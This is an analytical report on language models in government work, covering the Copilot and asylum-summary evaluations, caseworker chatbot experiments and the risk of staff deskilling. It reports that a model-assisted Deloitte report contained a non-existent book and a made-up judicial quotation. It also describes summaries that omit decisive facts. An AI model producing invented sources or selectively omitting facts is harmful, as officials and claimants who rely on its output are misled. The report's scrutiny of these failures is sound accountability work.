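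Studies of the work itself were less encouraging. In an evaluation of Copilot published in 2025, Britain's Department for Business and Trade combined users' diaries with observed tasks. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than non-users. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in a spreadsheet, although users had recorded time savings on data analysis in their diaries. The department found no good evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

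Australia's corporate regulator ran a test closer to policy work in early 2024. Staff and a language model each summarised submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, and assessors who did not know which was which gave the human summaries 81 per cent of the available marks and the model's 47 per cent. The test used only five submissions and Llama 2, now a very old model, so the scores do not show how well current systems would perform. The design is still worth copying, because an official who has not read a submission will struggle to judge a summary of it.

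### The references in Deloitte's report

In late 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that it credited a law professor he knew of with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist. In October, the Associated Press reported that he had found about 20 errors, including a made-up quotation attributed to a judge in the Federal Court case about Robodebt, the unlawful debt scheme.

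In October the department published a corrected version with 127 sources instead of the original 141. It disclosed that the authors had used a tool that the department had licensed, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee but did not say whether AI had caused the errors. The department said that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. This is reassuring only if the recommendations never depended on the missing sources, but then it is unclear why the report cited them.

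Several people could have caught these errors. Whoever added each reference should have opened the source first, and was best placed to do so because they knew which passages a model had helped to write. Deloitte's reviewers could have looked up every entry before the firm signed off the report. Checking all 141 references at five minutes each would have taken about 12 hours, which is very little for a contract of that size. The department could have done the same before paying, and its lawyers could have compared the quotation with the court's record. Instead, a stranger who knew the field caught the errors after publication.

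Software can now search for each title, which would have exposed the invented book. Somebody still has to read the sources to find any place where the report misstates what a real source says.

### Drafting regulations

Some governments want language models to draft regulations. ProPublica reported in January 2026, in *Government by AI?*, that the US Department of Transportation planned to do this with Google's Gemini and had already used it on an unpublished aviation rule. Officials wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, with Gemini producing its text in about 20 minutes. At a demonstration, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that "we want good enough", not a perfect rule or even a very good one.

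The case for speed is reasonable, since federal rules can take years and delaying a safety rule can lead to deaths. Much of a regulation is also formulaic, and lawyers can correct a draft. But the department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals, and some of its staff told ProPublica that writing them takes years of experience with the subject and the case law. Mike Horton, formerly the department's acting head of AI, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules. That comparison will become less accurate as models improve. The objection about expertise will hold for longer, because reviewers need expertise to notice what a plausible draft has left out.

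The presenter also described the preamble, the long explanation that comes before the rule, as "word salad" that a model could easily supply. Having a model write it seems the weakest part of the plan. American courts judge a rule partly by the agency's reasons for it, which the preamble sets out. If a model composes those reasons after officials have chosen the rule, the preamble may give reasons that no official had.

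Governments also use models to decide which existing rules to remove. In July 2025 the *Washington Post* described a tool that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had built to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. The tool had gone through more than 1,000 sections of housing rules in under two weeks. A housing department employee said it had made several errors, flagging rules as misinterpretations of the law when their wording was correct. Staff who knew the law caught these errors.

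American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. An agency could now use a language model to write the proposal, sort the comments and draft the replies. A pharmacist who commented on a flu vaccine rule might then receive a published reply even though no official had read the comment.

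## Language models in casework

Caseworkers now use language models to summarise case files, look up policy and answer questions about eligibility. A case file concerns one person or family, and a single sentence in it can decide the outcome. Omissions are therefore riskier than in summaries of public consultations, where leaving out one response usually does not change the policy because somebody else has often made the same point.

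### How a summary can steer a decision

Suppose a man claims asylum in Britain because a militia in his home district has threatened to kill him. The government can refuse his claim if he could reasonably live in safety elsewhere in his country. On page 31 of his interview transcript, he says that his cousin moved to the capital to escape the militia. In the next sentence, he adds that the militia found the cousin there within a month.

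A language model's one-page summary mentions the cousin's move but omits the sentence about what happened next. An official who relies on the summary may refuse the claim because the cousin seems to have got away, while one who has read the missing sentence knows that the militia can reach people in the capital and may well grant asylum.

The summary contains only true statements and recommends nothing, but it still affects the decision because the model chose which facts the official would see. Their order can matter too. If the summary opens with two conflicting dates that the man gave for a threat, the official may doubt everything that follows.

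An official who disagrees with a risk score knows there is a score to question, but an official who reads a language model's summary of a transcript cannot tell from the summary alone that a sentence has been left out. Officials who write their own notes have at least had to read the transcript.

### The Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives asylum caseworkers two tools built on a language model. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in each country. Alsherif and Deen (2026) point out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that both tools write new text, so either can omit something important. For example, the search tool could report that a country's capital is generally safe but leave out an exception for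 people being hunted by a militia.

The Home Office piloted both tools in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). It tested the summaries in two offices over two eight-week phases. Sixty caseworkers had access to them in the first phase and 45 in the second, with 15 in a comparison group each time. Staff logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. The search pilot, in two other offices, had 50 users and a comparison group of 30.

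Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32 per cent, which implies that a review took about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved 37 minutes a case, 12 before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. These figures are rough because staff reported their own times and the department chose offices based on availability.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. This protected claimants, but it also meant the pilot could not show whether caseworkers would have noticed the faults themselves.

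The department also reviewed a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tools, but the pilot was too small for this to be very reassuring. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the borders inspector, Tuckett (2026), reports that about 6 per cent of asylum decisions got the lowest score in routine checks in the year to October 2025. That score generally means the outcome was probably wrong. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6 to 9 per cent, the department would have needed to review about 1,200 decisions in each group.

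The pilot also did not establish whether the tools were worth their cost or whether they affected some groups of claimants differently. None of the caseworkers the department interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decision, but they would have found it hard to notice the effect of a fact missing from a summary. Critics often cite the finding that 23 per cent of users were not fully confident in the summaries, but only 26 people answered that survey, so the figure represents about six people.

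Ministers maintain that the summaries save 23 minutes and that caseworkers still read all the evidence. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) argues that those minutes were previously spent on the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead. This slightly overstates the case, because people read faster when they already know the outline of a story, and some users described the summary as a refresher. But the department did not measure how much of each transcript caseworkers read.

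### After the rollout

All asylum caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summarisation tool since April 2026. In *Asylum*, Norris (2026), the minister responsible, told Parliament that caseworkers could not use the summarisation tool to decide a claim. Specialists no longer check every summary before caseworkers use it. Instead, they checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22 per cent failed. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 56 went to a second review and 30 of those failed it, about 15 per cent of the 203.

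Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9 per cent, but the department seems to have changed what counts as a failure. Under the current rule, which Illingworth quotes, a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail on that score. The summary about the cousin is consistent with the transcript and gives a fair idea of the claim, so it could pass.

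Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* objects that specialists checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries, a figure estimated from the department's caseload. If the department chose the 203 summaries they checked at random, they are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points, however many summaries there were in total. A stronger objection is that checking a sample does not help claimants whose summaries were not checked. The department has stopped testing the search tool, but it logs every question staff ask the tool, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, so an auditor could still examine how they use it.

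Working conditions make staff more likely to rely on summaries. In Tuckett's survey from July 2025, 84 per cent of caseworkers thought senior managers cared most about the quantity of their output. Caseworkers who left had typically done the job for only about 11 months. Inspectors found that staff had used general chatbots such as ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. If the department suspended its own tools, as Open Rights Group wants, some caseworkers might turn to these chatbots instead.

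In October 2026 the inspector was considering whether to investigate the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions, and that it had promised to publish updated evaluations. These should show whether the time savings lasted. Open Rights Group calculates that the department has made about 42 per cent fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Many things besides the tools could explain the fall, including staff turnover and changes in priorities.

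### Finding the missing sentence

Comparing each statement in a summary with the transcript would expose an invented fact, but it might not reveal what happened to the cousin, because every statement in the summary is correct. Page references would help more, because an official who looked up the cousin's move would find the crucial sentence beside it. They would not help if the summary had left out the cousin entirely. The designers left references out of the pilot summaries to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers complained that this limited the time they saved.

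Before reading the summary, officials could instead write down the questions the law requires them to answer, such as whether the militia could find the man elsewhere. They or a second language model could then search the transcript for anything relevant to each question. This should work better than asking for a general summary because the search has a definite target, but it would miss a fact that matters for a reason nobody thought of.

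The man himself would very likely notice the omission if he saw the summary. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office does not show them the summary or tell them that it has used AI on their case. Showing them the summary would take time and often require a translator. If the official refuses the claim and explains that the man could live in the capital, the man will learn of the mistake then and can appeal.

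A claimant has no reason to appeal if an omission from a language model's summary leads to a wrongful grant. To find wrongful grants as well as wrongful refusals, the department could have experienced officials decide a random sample of cases again from the full transcript, without seeing the summary or the first decision. Officials disagree about hard cases anyway, so the department would also need to repeat decisions on cases first decided without a summary. If the first and second decisions differed more often in cases with a summary, the model would probably be the cause.

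### Years of child-welfare notes

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* describes a Canadian child-welfare agency that wanted to know why it stayed involved with some families for so long. Child-welfare files can grow for years, and the agency gave researchers 52,748 notes on 720 families. The researchers used a small version of Llama 3.1 that they could run on their own computers without sending confidential notes to a technology company.

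A researcher read all 6,031 notes on 100 of the families and marked whether each showed work on an activity in the family's plan, such as a parent learning to control his anger. The model did the same. It agreed with the researcher on 80 per cent of notes in the shortest cases and 73 per cent in those that lasted about eight months to a year, but chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly half. In the longer cases, the model wrongly marked 47 per cent of the irrelevant notes as relevant.

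Some of the mistakes came from gaps in the model's knowledge. When a plan told parents to prepare a "safety plan", which has a specific meaning in social work, the model accepted notes about safety in general. It also did not recognise that a hospital's initials and a reference to a "Form 1" concerned a mother's mental-health care.

Other cases were hard for the researchers too. One plan called for separated parents to see a mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. Managers might regard this as outside the plan because it was not her job, while caseworkers might count it as progress because they often do such things to build trust with a family. The agency has to decide what it means by progress before any model can judge such cases correctly.

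The themes the model traced showed that, in the longest cases, work on the plan gave way to new problems, such as drug use or a parent's arrest. A supervisor could see from a chart of this shift that the plan is out of date. But the researchers had already picked out the relevant notes by hand, and they only spot-checked the model's themes.

### Chatbots that advise caseworkers

Caseworkers also need to know the rules, and here researchers can measure the effect of a right or wrong suggestion more directly. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran a randomised experiment with 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for benefits but do not decide the claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme. A control group worked alone, and the rest saw a chatbot's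 suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

| Accuracy of chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers | Accuracy of caseworkers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

Even the least accurate chatbots helped caseworkers on average, but a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by two-thirds on the questions that caseworkers found easiest without help. If 75 per cent of them would have answered such a question correctly alone, only about 25 per cent would do so after seeing the wrong suggestion. A chatbot can therefore help a client with unusual circumstances but harm one whose ordinary question the caseworker would have answered correctly, and an agency that looks only at average accuracy will not see that harm.

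Caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, their accuracy rose from 22 per cent without help to 65 per cent with a chatbot that was always right, so they still got about a third of the answers wrong with the correct one on the screen. Automation bias and excessive distrust can evidently occur in the same group of people, who often cannot tell when the chatbot is right. Beyond a certain point, making the chatbot more accurate will achieve little unless caseworkers can tell when to trust it.

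The test was harder than normal work, because the researchers asked caseworkers not to use Google or other tools and chose questions that trained eligibility staff often get wrong. The experiment grew out of a real chatbot built by Nava, a company that designs digital public services and employs one of the researchers. That chatbot answered 85 per cent of the study's questions correctly. Nava also tried it in Los Angeles for 14 weeks, and use tended to decline, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. Newer staff benefited most, according to *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, but they are also likely to be the least able to recognise a wrong answer.

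### Combining a language model with coded rules

A hybrid system uses a language model to interpret what people write and coded rules for the legal reasoning. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish design that represents the rules as a graph. Each box is an action by the citizen, the official or the computer. Arrows between the boxes determine which actions must come first, which become compulsory and which are no longer possible.

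One of their graphs covers part of the procedure for giving extra grants to students with disabilities. If the case manager asks a student for more medical information, the manager must set a deadline. The student can send the information or ask for more time. If the student asks for more time, the manager must decide on the deadline again, though it may stay the same. If the student does neither, the computer closes the request when the deadline passes, and the agency decides using the information it has, which often means a rejection. The warning about this appears on page 14 of a 21-page guideline, where a student could easily miss it.

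The team has built a working chatbot for a different set of rules, Denmark's former advice for people who had been near someone with Covid-19. The rules select a question, such as whether the user lives with the infected person, and the user can reply in ordinary language. When one user replied "No way, it is my neighbor", the language model translated this into "No" and passed it to the rules, which selected the next question. The chatbot shows its interpretation under each reply, and the user can correct it. If the model also infers the answer to a later question, the user must confirm that answer before the rules use it.

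This design prevents the model from inventing a rule or skipping a compulsory step, but the model can still misunderstand the user. Suppose the grant system had such a chatbot, and a student wrote that her specialist was away until after the deadline. She probably wants more time. If the model treats her message as a comment instead of a request, the deadline will pass and the result will be wrong even though the system applied the rules correctly. The software can check that an entry is a date or one of the permitted options, but not that it is what the person meant.

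Somebody must also translate the law into the graph, which involves choices about what the law means, and graphs become hard to follow beyond 20 or 30 actions. Chalkidis and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that sells the graph software, have not yet tested the chatbot with caseworkers. They plan to start with invented cases that caseworkers have reviewed.

### Agents that carry a case through several steps

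According to a news report listed in Nava PBC's *Caseworker Empowerment Toolkit*, Riverside County in California is experimenting with an agent (a language model that can act through other software). The agent takes on administrative tasks to give caseworkers more time with people who receive benefits. Danish agencies already run the steps of real cases with the graph software, which follows coded rules. An agent could also write to claimants and interpret their replies.

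Suppose an AI agent finds that a benefit claim lacks proof of rent and asks the claimant for her tenancy agreement. She replies that she has no written agreement and offers bank statements showing her rent. The agent files her reply as general correspondence and drafts a refusal because she has not sent the agreement. The official sees the draft and a note that the document did not arrive by the deadline. The note is true, so the official approves the refusal. If the agency's rules allow other proof of rent, the claimant has lost a benefit to which she may be entitled.

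The official had the power to stop the refusal but no reason to use it. The official would have needed to see the claimant's own message beside the agent's account of it to catch the mistake. An agency could require approval of every step, but that would use up most of the time the agent saves, and busy staff would probably start approving steps without reading them. Requiring approval only before steps that are hard for the claimant to undo, such as closing a request for evidence or stopping a payment, makes more sense. Letting the agent send a reminder without approval carries much less risk.

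## What happens to an organisation's knowledge over time

Officials who approve an AI agent's work can reliably catch its mistakes only if they know how to handle the cases themselves. Many of today's officials learned their job before the software arrived. As they retire, agencies will depend on people who have never worked without it.

Four different processes are often described together as institutional knowledge moving from people to systems. Copying turns experts' rules of thumb into software criteria, and the experts keep their knowledge. Decay, or deskilling, happens when staff gradually lose a skill they no longer practise, and the skill may not end up anywhere else. Relocation happens when developers or suppliers know things about an agency's decisions that its officials do not. Creation happens when staff learn by running, questioning and repairing the system. All four can happen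 in one office at the same time, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Copying rules of thumb into software

Suppose an officer who checks employers' applications to hire foreign workers has learned to look more closely at any firm that wants more workers than its premises could hold. If she explains this rule to a developer, software can compare the number of workers with the floor area and flag the application before anyone reads it. The agency can then apply her rule to every application, including those her less experienced colleagues handle, and keep using it after she retires.

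Canada's federal government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. Departments intended about 86 per cent of the systems for their own employees. Many help staff choose which cases to take first, find relevant precedents, or notice unusual cases. Officials have long used rules of thumb for such tasks, such as starting with the cases that look riskiest. Das and colleagues conclude that these rules have moved "upstream", from an official's decision on a case to an earlier point, when software influences which cases get attention.

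One Canadian system highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Another stores the knowledge of experienced foreign aid evaluators as machine-readable markers. The border agency's name-matching system uses 28 banks of personal data to produce ranked matches and security flags. The register contains almost nothing about how border officers review these flags, so a reader cannot tell whether officers must act on them or may ignore them.

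The study covers departments' written descriptions of their systems, not how officers use them. Its conclusion about copying is an inference from the resemblance between the software's tasks and officials' habits. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a criterion came from an experienced officer or a statistical procedure. Das and colleagues also note that entries rarely describe how departments train staff to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. This omission is weak evidence of poor training, because the fields they list for each entry do not include training.

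### What resists copying

Some of the officer's skill at spotting sham firms is probably tacit, so an interview with her will produce an incomplete set of rules.

A statistical model can overcome part of this problem. If the facts the officer responds to are in the files, a model trained on her past decisions may reproduce a pattern that she could not put into words. Angelova and colleagues' models of bail judges did this well enough to outperform the weaker judges, but not the better ones, who also used information the models lacked.

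The knowledge that is hardest to copy depends on things nobody records, such as a claimant's pause before she answers "I manage". An experienced assessor also knows what to ask next, and so can get information that isn't in any file. Experienced staff can recognise when a rule has stopped working. If firms start hiring people who work from home, an officer reviewing applications may realise after a few odd ones that floor area is no longer a useful check. Software that checks floor area will go on flagging these firms until somebody changes it.

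*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* concludes from the Canadian child-welfare notes that language models alone do not replicate the repeated discussion and revision through which caseworkers reach decisions. Even a much better model than the one tested could not learn from informal conversations that nobody wrote down.

Experts may also be unwilling to let a machine use what they know. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own field. Those in human resources, for example, dealt with an employee who complained about a manager but did not want the complaint filed. A language model then turned each participant's answer, reasoning and conversations with simulated colleagues into reusable knowledge. Of the 31 participants asked to share this knowledge with human professionals,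 30 agreed. Only 23 of the 30 asked to share it with AI systems did, and participants worried about losing control of their knowledge and being replaced.

The experiment was small and did not include a group of officials, who may have less choice about what their employer does with their work. But even if an agency orders its experts to cooperate, an expert who fears for her job can leave out the exceptions that make her rule work, and the developer is unlikely to know that anything is missing.

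### Do officials lose skills they no longer practise?

Very little direct evidence shows that officials lose skills when they use AI. Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that caseworkers who rely on a capable chatbot could gradually lose their expertise, but they infer this from research on other workers. In *Fault Lines* (2026), people who work in or with the British public sector worried that officials trust AI too much. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary described "something completely different". If she had not read the summary, the client might have received the wrong care plan. The example shows why her skill matters, but it is not evidence that officials are losing such skills.

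The closest thing to evidence about officials comes from the Swedish Public Employment Service. In 2012 it introduced a tool, which predated the algorithm Rambjer studied, to estimate a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment and recommend whether to offer early help. Assadi and Lundin (2015), in *Tenure and street-level bureaucrats*, surveyed caseworkers in late 2013 and used about 1,500 of the responses. Of the caseworkers with up to five years' experience, 73 per cent always or almost always used the tool, compared with 64 per cent of those with more than 25 years.

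Assadi and Lundin then allowed for differences in caseworkers' age, education, attitudes and office. Each extra year of experience reduced the likelihood of consistent use by about half a percentage point, or 10 points over 20 years. Experienced caseworkers also considered the recommendation less carefully and followed it less often. The pattern was much stronger among men than among women, and the researchers could not explain why.

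Interviews with 23 caseworkers suggest a reason for the overall pattern. Senior staff said they had met so many jobseekers that they could judge a case without the tool. A newcomer said she would follow the tool's "no" if she had nothing to support her own view that someone needed early help. If she does this for years, she may get little practice in defending her own judgements.

This finding concerns reliance on the tool and does not show that caseworkers lost skill. The tool was less than two years old, so they had had hardly any time to forget anything, and nobody tested their skill. Newcomers may also become more confident and less dependent with experience, as their predecessors apparently did. Assadi and Lundin surveyed people only once, so they could not track such changes. When they left out caseworkers hired after the tool arrived, the estimated effects became slightly smaller,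 and the effects on two of the three measures could be due to chance, partly because the sample was almost 30 per cent smaller.

The senior caseworkers' confidence may also have been misplaced. Rambjer later found that most caseworkers in the same service did worse than its newer algorithm. Among American bail judges, experience did not predict who would do well. Agencies should check whether their staff have a skill before worrying about losing it.

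Medicine offers better evidence of decay. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found bowel growths that can become cancerous. Before the centres introduced an AI aid, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of patients. A few months afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without the aid. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

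The evidence from offices is weaker. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and found that those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about their tasks. But people can put less thought into a task without losing the ability to do it. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) argues that workers can lose expertise without noticing until they need it.

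The Polish result is a good reason to test officials, but agencies cannot use it to predict how much skill they will lose. Looking for growths on a screen is a well-defined task that doctors repeat many times a week. Reading an asylum transcript for the one sentence that matters is similar in some ways, and an official who reads summaries instead will get less practice at it. Persuading a frightened parent to talk is a different kind of skill, and software that takes over the paperwork could give a social worker more time to practise it. Officials also receive less feedback than doctors do, so a decline in their skills might take longer to notice.

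An official may lose a skill even though the job looks much the same from outside. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that people who always delegate the same task first may lose the narrow skill it requires. There is no sure remedy, because that task may be the one it makes most sense to delegate. British policy encourages this kind of delegation. In March 2025, Keir Starmer told the civil service that nobody should spend substantive time on a task that digital tools or AI can do better, faster and to the same standard (Monge, *Government is a messy job*, 2026). That is sensible for adding up points on a form but riskier for reading files, because officials need that skill to check what the machine has written.

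### Knowledge held by developers and suppliers

Developers learn a lot about an agency's decisions when they build its software, and officials may not learn the same things even if they help. In *Public Organizations in Transition*, Van Krimpen (2026) studied a machine-learning project in which developers and future users worked together. This blurred the boundaries between the two groups on the surface, but deep differences in language and understanding remained. For example, a developer might call a model accurate because most of its predictions are right, while an inspector wants to know whether it finds the dangerous factories. A new boundary also appeared between users who had taken part and those who had not. If an agency consults five of its several hundred caseworkers, those five may therefore be the only ones who understand the system.

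At the Swedish employment service, caseworkers received very little of the information behind their own decisions. Berman, de Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024), in *Trustworthy AI in the public sector*, examined the algorithm whose recommendations Rambjer later compared with caseworkers' choices, a neural network trained on 1.1 million jobseeker records. Caseworkers saw its recommendation and a list of the ten most important factors. But the agency had programmed the list to always put the current length of unemployment first, whether or not it mattered most in that case.

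Caseworkers could not see the estimated chance of finding work, or the thresholds that turned this estimate into a recommendation. The agency adjusted the thresholds from time to time to fit its budget and targets. Two long-term unemployed people might have estimated chances of 5 and 45 per cent, and the system would classify both as too far from the job market for the programme. The caseworker could not tell that the second person was close to the threshold. The software also wrote the explanation for the jobseeker, and the agency told caseworkers not to change it.

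It is unclear whether anyone else had the knowledge that caseworkers lacked. A strategist at the agency told the researchers that staff could try to describe the factors but could not explain a particular decision. Berman and colleagues suspect that managers did not fully understand what kind of algorithm they had. When the researchers asked for more detailed accuracy figures, the agency said it had not saved the original data. The agency had also tested a simpler model that was easier to explain. That model was 74 per cent accurate, compared with 68 per cent for the neural network, but it predicted a slightly different outcome.

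The agency had created a good way to learn whether the programme helped jobseekers. For people close to a threshold, the software sometimes reversed the recommendation at random, so that researchers could compare outcomes for similar jobseekers who did and did not join. Berman and colleagues found no published results from this, and no study that compared caseworkers' decisions with and without the tool.

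When a supplier builds the system, some of the knowledge is outside the agency. In Canada, departments developed 43 per cent of the registered systems themselves and bought 38 per cent from outside vendors. Microsoft supplied 46 systems, or about three in ten of those bought from vendors. These figures are only a rough guide to dependence, because a department can replace a transcription tool far more easily than the software that holds its case records. Van Krimpen lists excessive dependence on American generative AI as a strategic risk for public organisations. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* adds that buying AI can give companies power over agencies, especially agencies that lack the resources to involve their own practitioners in the design.

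Dependence becomes a practical problem when a supplier changes or withdraws a model. An agency can test the replacement itself if it has kept a set of old cases with known answers. Otherwise, it has to trust the supplier or wait for complaints. In November 2026, a British minister told Parliament that the government does not track the use of AI models centrally. Departments may keep good records of their own, but if a widely used model turned out to have a fault, ministers would presumably have to ask each department which services were affected.

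### Learning to run the system

Officials also gain knowledge when their agency adopts AI. *Smart Technology and the Emergence of Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Vogl, Seidelin and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey, interviews and two case studies on how British councils were adopting chatbots and predictive tools. It uses the term "algorithmic bureaucracy" for a form of organisation in which people, algorithms and machine-readable files deal with complex problems together. The paper argues that discretion does not simply pass from caseworkers to designers, because people with different kinds of knowledge help design and introduce a system. It advises councils to use their own staff as much as possible, since outsiders may not know local needs.

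*Algorithmic bureaucracy* (2019), an earlier paper from the same research, suggests two ways councils might become better at solving social problems. Explanations of how an algorithm works could make staff more competent, or algorithms could handle complicated rules and institutions much better than people do. Staff would know more in the first case, but in the second the council might improve even if staff knew less, at least until something went wrong. The councils were only beginning to adopt these tools, so the research is better evidence of what might happen than of what staff learned.

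Van Krimpen also worked with a public organisation on making its AI models easier to explain. Regular contact between developers and other staff helped because people learned about the models, not because the models became more transparent. An agency may therefore be able to explain its system only while the people who understand it still work there.

In Michigan, the state unemployment agency laid off many experienced staff before it had learned to run the system that replaced them. *More than a digital system* (Giest and Klievink, 2022) describes how the agency bought an automated system, MiDAS, for $47 million and laid off 432 people, about a third of its workforce. The system accused roughly 48,000 people of fraud, five times as many as before. A 2016 audit found actual fraud in only 8 per cent of the cases that went to appeal. By then the agency was failing to answer 89 per cent of telephone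 calls, so people had little chance of explaining a mistake. The state later required staff to make fraud decisions themselves. The agency also hired people for new jobs, largely to monitor the use of the system, and brought in contractors to answer calls, establish facts and settle simple disputes.

The Michigan agency lost much of its knowledge by dismissing the people who had it, long before their skills could fade. The new staff brought some knowledge back, but monitoring a system requires different knowledge from investigating a claim.

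The Dutch childcare benefits office kept its officials and their formal job descriptions, so managers did not notice how much its risk-scoring model had changed the work. Officials received the hundred applications with the highest scores but did not know why the model had selected them, which Giest and Klievink describe as "a shift of knowledge from the professional to the system". A "high" risk meant only that an application scored above the rest. Staff who thought a parent had made an honest mistake had no effective way to report this as a problem with the system.

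Giest and Klievink chose two notorious failures and relied mainly on public documents, so their study cannot show how often this happens. Still, both agencies failed to plan for what their staff would need to learn. An official who finds a fault in the model adds to the agency's knowledge only if someone is responsible for recording and correcting it.

### When a model learns from its own judgements

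Decay and copying can reinforce each other if developers train the next version of a model on decisions that officials made with the help of the current one. Suppose a model recommends granting or refusing each of 10,000 claims and gets 1,000 wrong. Experienced officials notice 60 per cent of the errors. Their successors, who have mostly learned the job by confirming the model's output, notice 20 per cent. For simplicity, assume neither group overrides a correct recommendation.

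| | Experienced officials | Their successors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors that officials correct | 600 | 200 |
| Agreement with the model | 94% | 98% |
| Wrong final decisions | 400 | 800 |

The model's accuracy has not changed, but the number of wrong decisions has doubled. The agency's records will make errors look rarer, because officials now agree with the model more often. A manager who reads 98 per cent agreement as a sign of accuracy may cut the time for reviews, and officials will then catch even fewer errors.

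If developers train a new model on these decisions, the training data will include the 800 mistakes as correct answers. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than scattered ones, which partly cancel out and may do little harm. If the old model tends to refuse people who have no written tenancy agreement, and officials go along with it, the new model can learn to refuse them as if that were agency policy. Das and colleagues similarly describe administrative data as "frozen bureaucratic interpretations". Once staff are expected to defer to a model trained on their own interpretations, the agency may find it hard to recognise that any of those interpretations were wrong.

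No study described here has followed this whole cycle in a public agency, so the cycle is an inference. There is some evidence for its separate steps. Newer caseworkers in Sweden relied more on the tool, and a chatbot's wrong suggestions misled caseworkers in Los Angeles even on easy questions. But the risk depends heavily on what the model predicts. An employment service can check other records to see whether a jobseeker found work, whatever the caseworker thought. A benefits agency that trains a model on officials' views of whether evidence is sufficient has no such independent check.

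An agency can weaken the cycle by recording whether the official saw the model's output before deciding. It can also ask officials to decide a random sample of cases without the model, and give those decisions more weight when it trains the next version. The agency has to know whether these officials can still decide cases well on their own, because the sample will help only if they can.

### Testing officials without the tool

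Šucha (2026), in *AI's Real Danger Is What It Does Well*, argues that institutions will not notice their judgement eroding, because they measure output and AI keeps output high. He proposes a "dependency index" to track what staff can still do without the system. His article is a commentary and does not prove that the erosion is happening, but an agency could use such an index to check.

To test whether officials become less accurate at deciding cases without an algorithmic tool, an agency would need a set of past cases for which a panel of experts has agreed on the right answer. Officials would decide some of these cases without the tool when they join, and different ones every year afterwards. To separate the effect of the tool from that of experience, the agency would compare offices that already have it with offices still waiting for it, as in the staggered trials that Wang and Baiocchi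 propose. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 70 to 66 per cent, it would need about 2,100 decisions from each group. If each official decided 20 cases, that would require just over 100 officials per group, and rather more in practice because decisions by the same official tend to be similar.

Officials should also decide some cases with the tool, including a few where researchers have planted a wrong recommendation or omitted a crucial fact from a summary. If officials do well with the tool but get worse without it, the agency's performance has come to depend on the software. If they do equally well without it, the agency has copied their knowledge and lost nothing. If they get better at finding the planted mistakes, they have learned something new about the system. To test whether knowledge has relocated to the supplier, the agency could ask its own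 staff, without the supplier's help, to explain a randomly chosen decision or to change a threshold and predict the effect.

A test that uses only written files would not measure some skills. An official may still read files well but have forgotten how to get a nervous claimant to mention a crucial fact. To test that skill, the agency would need interviews, perhaps with actors who reveal certain facts only if the official asks the right question.

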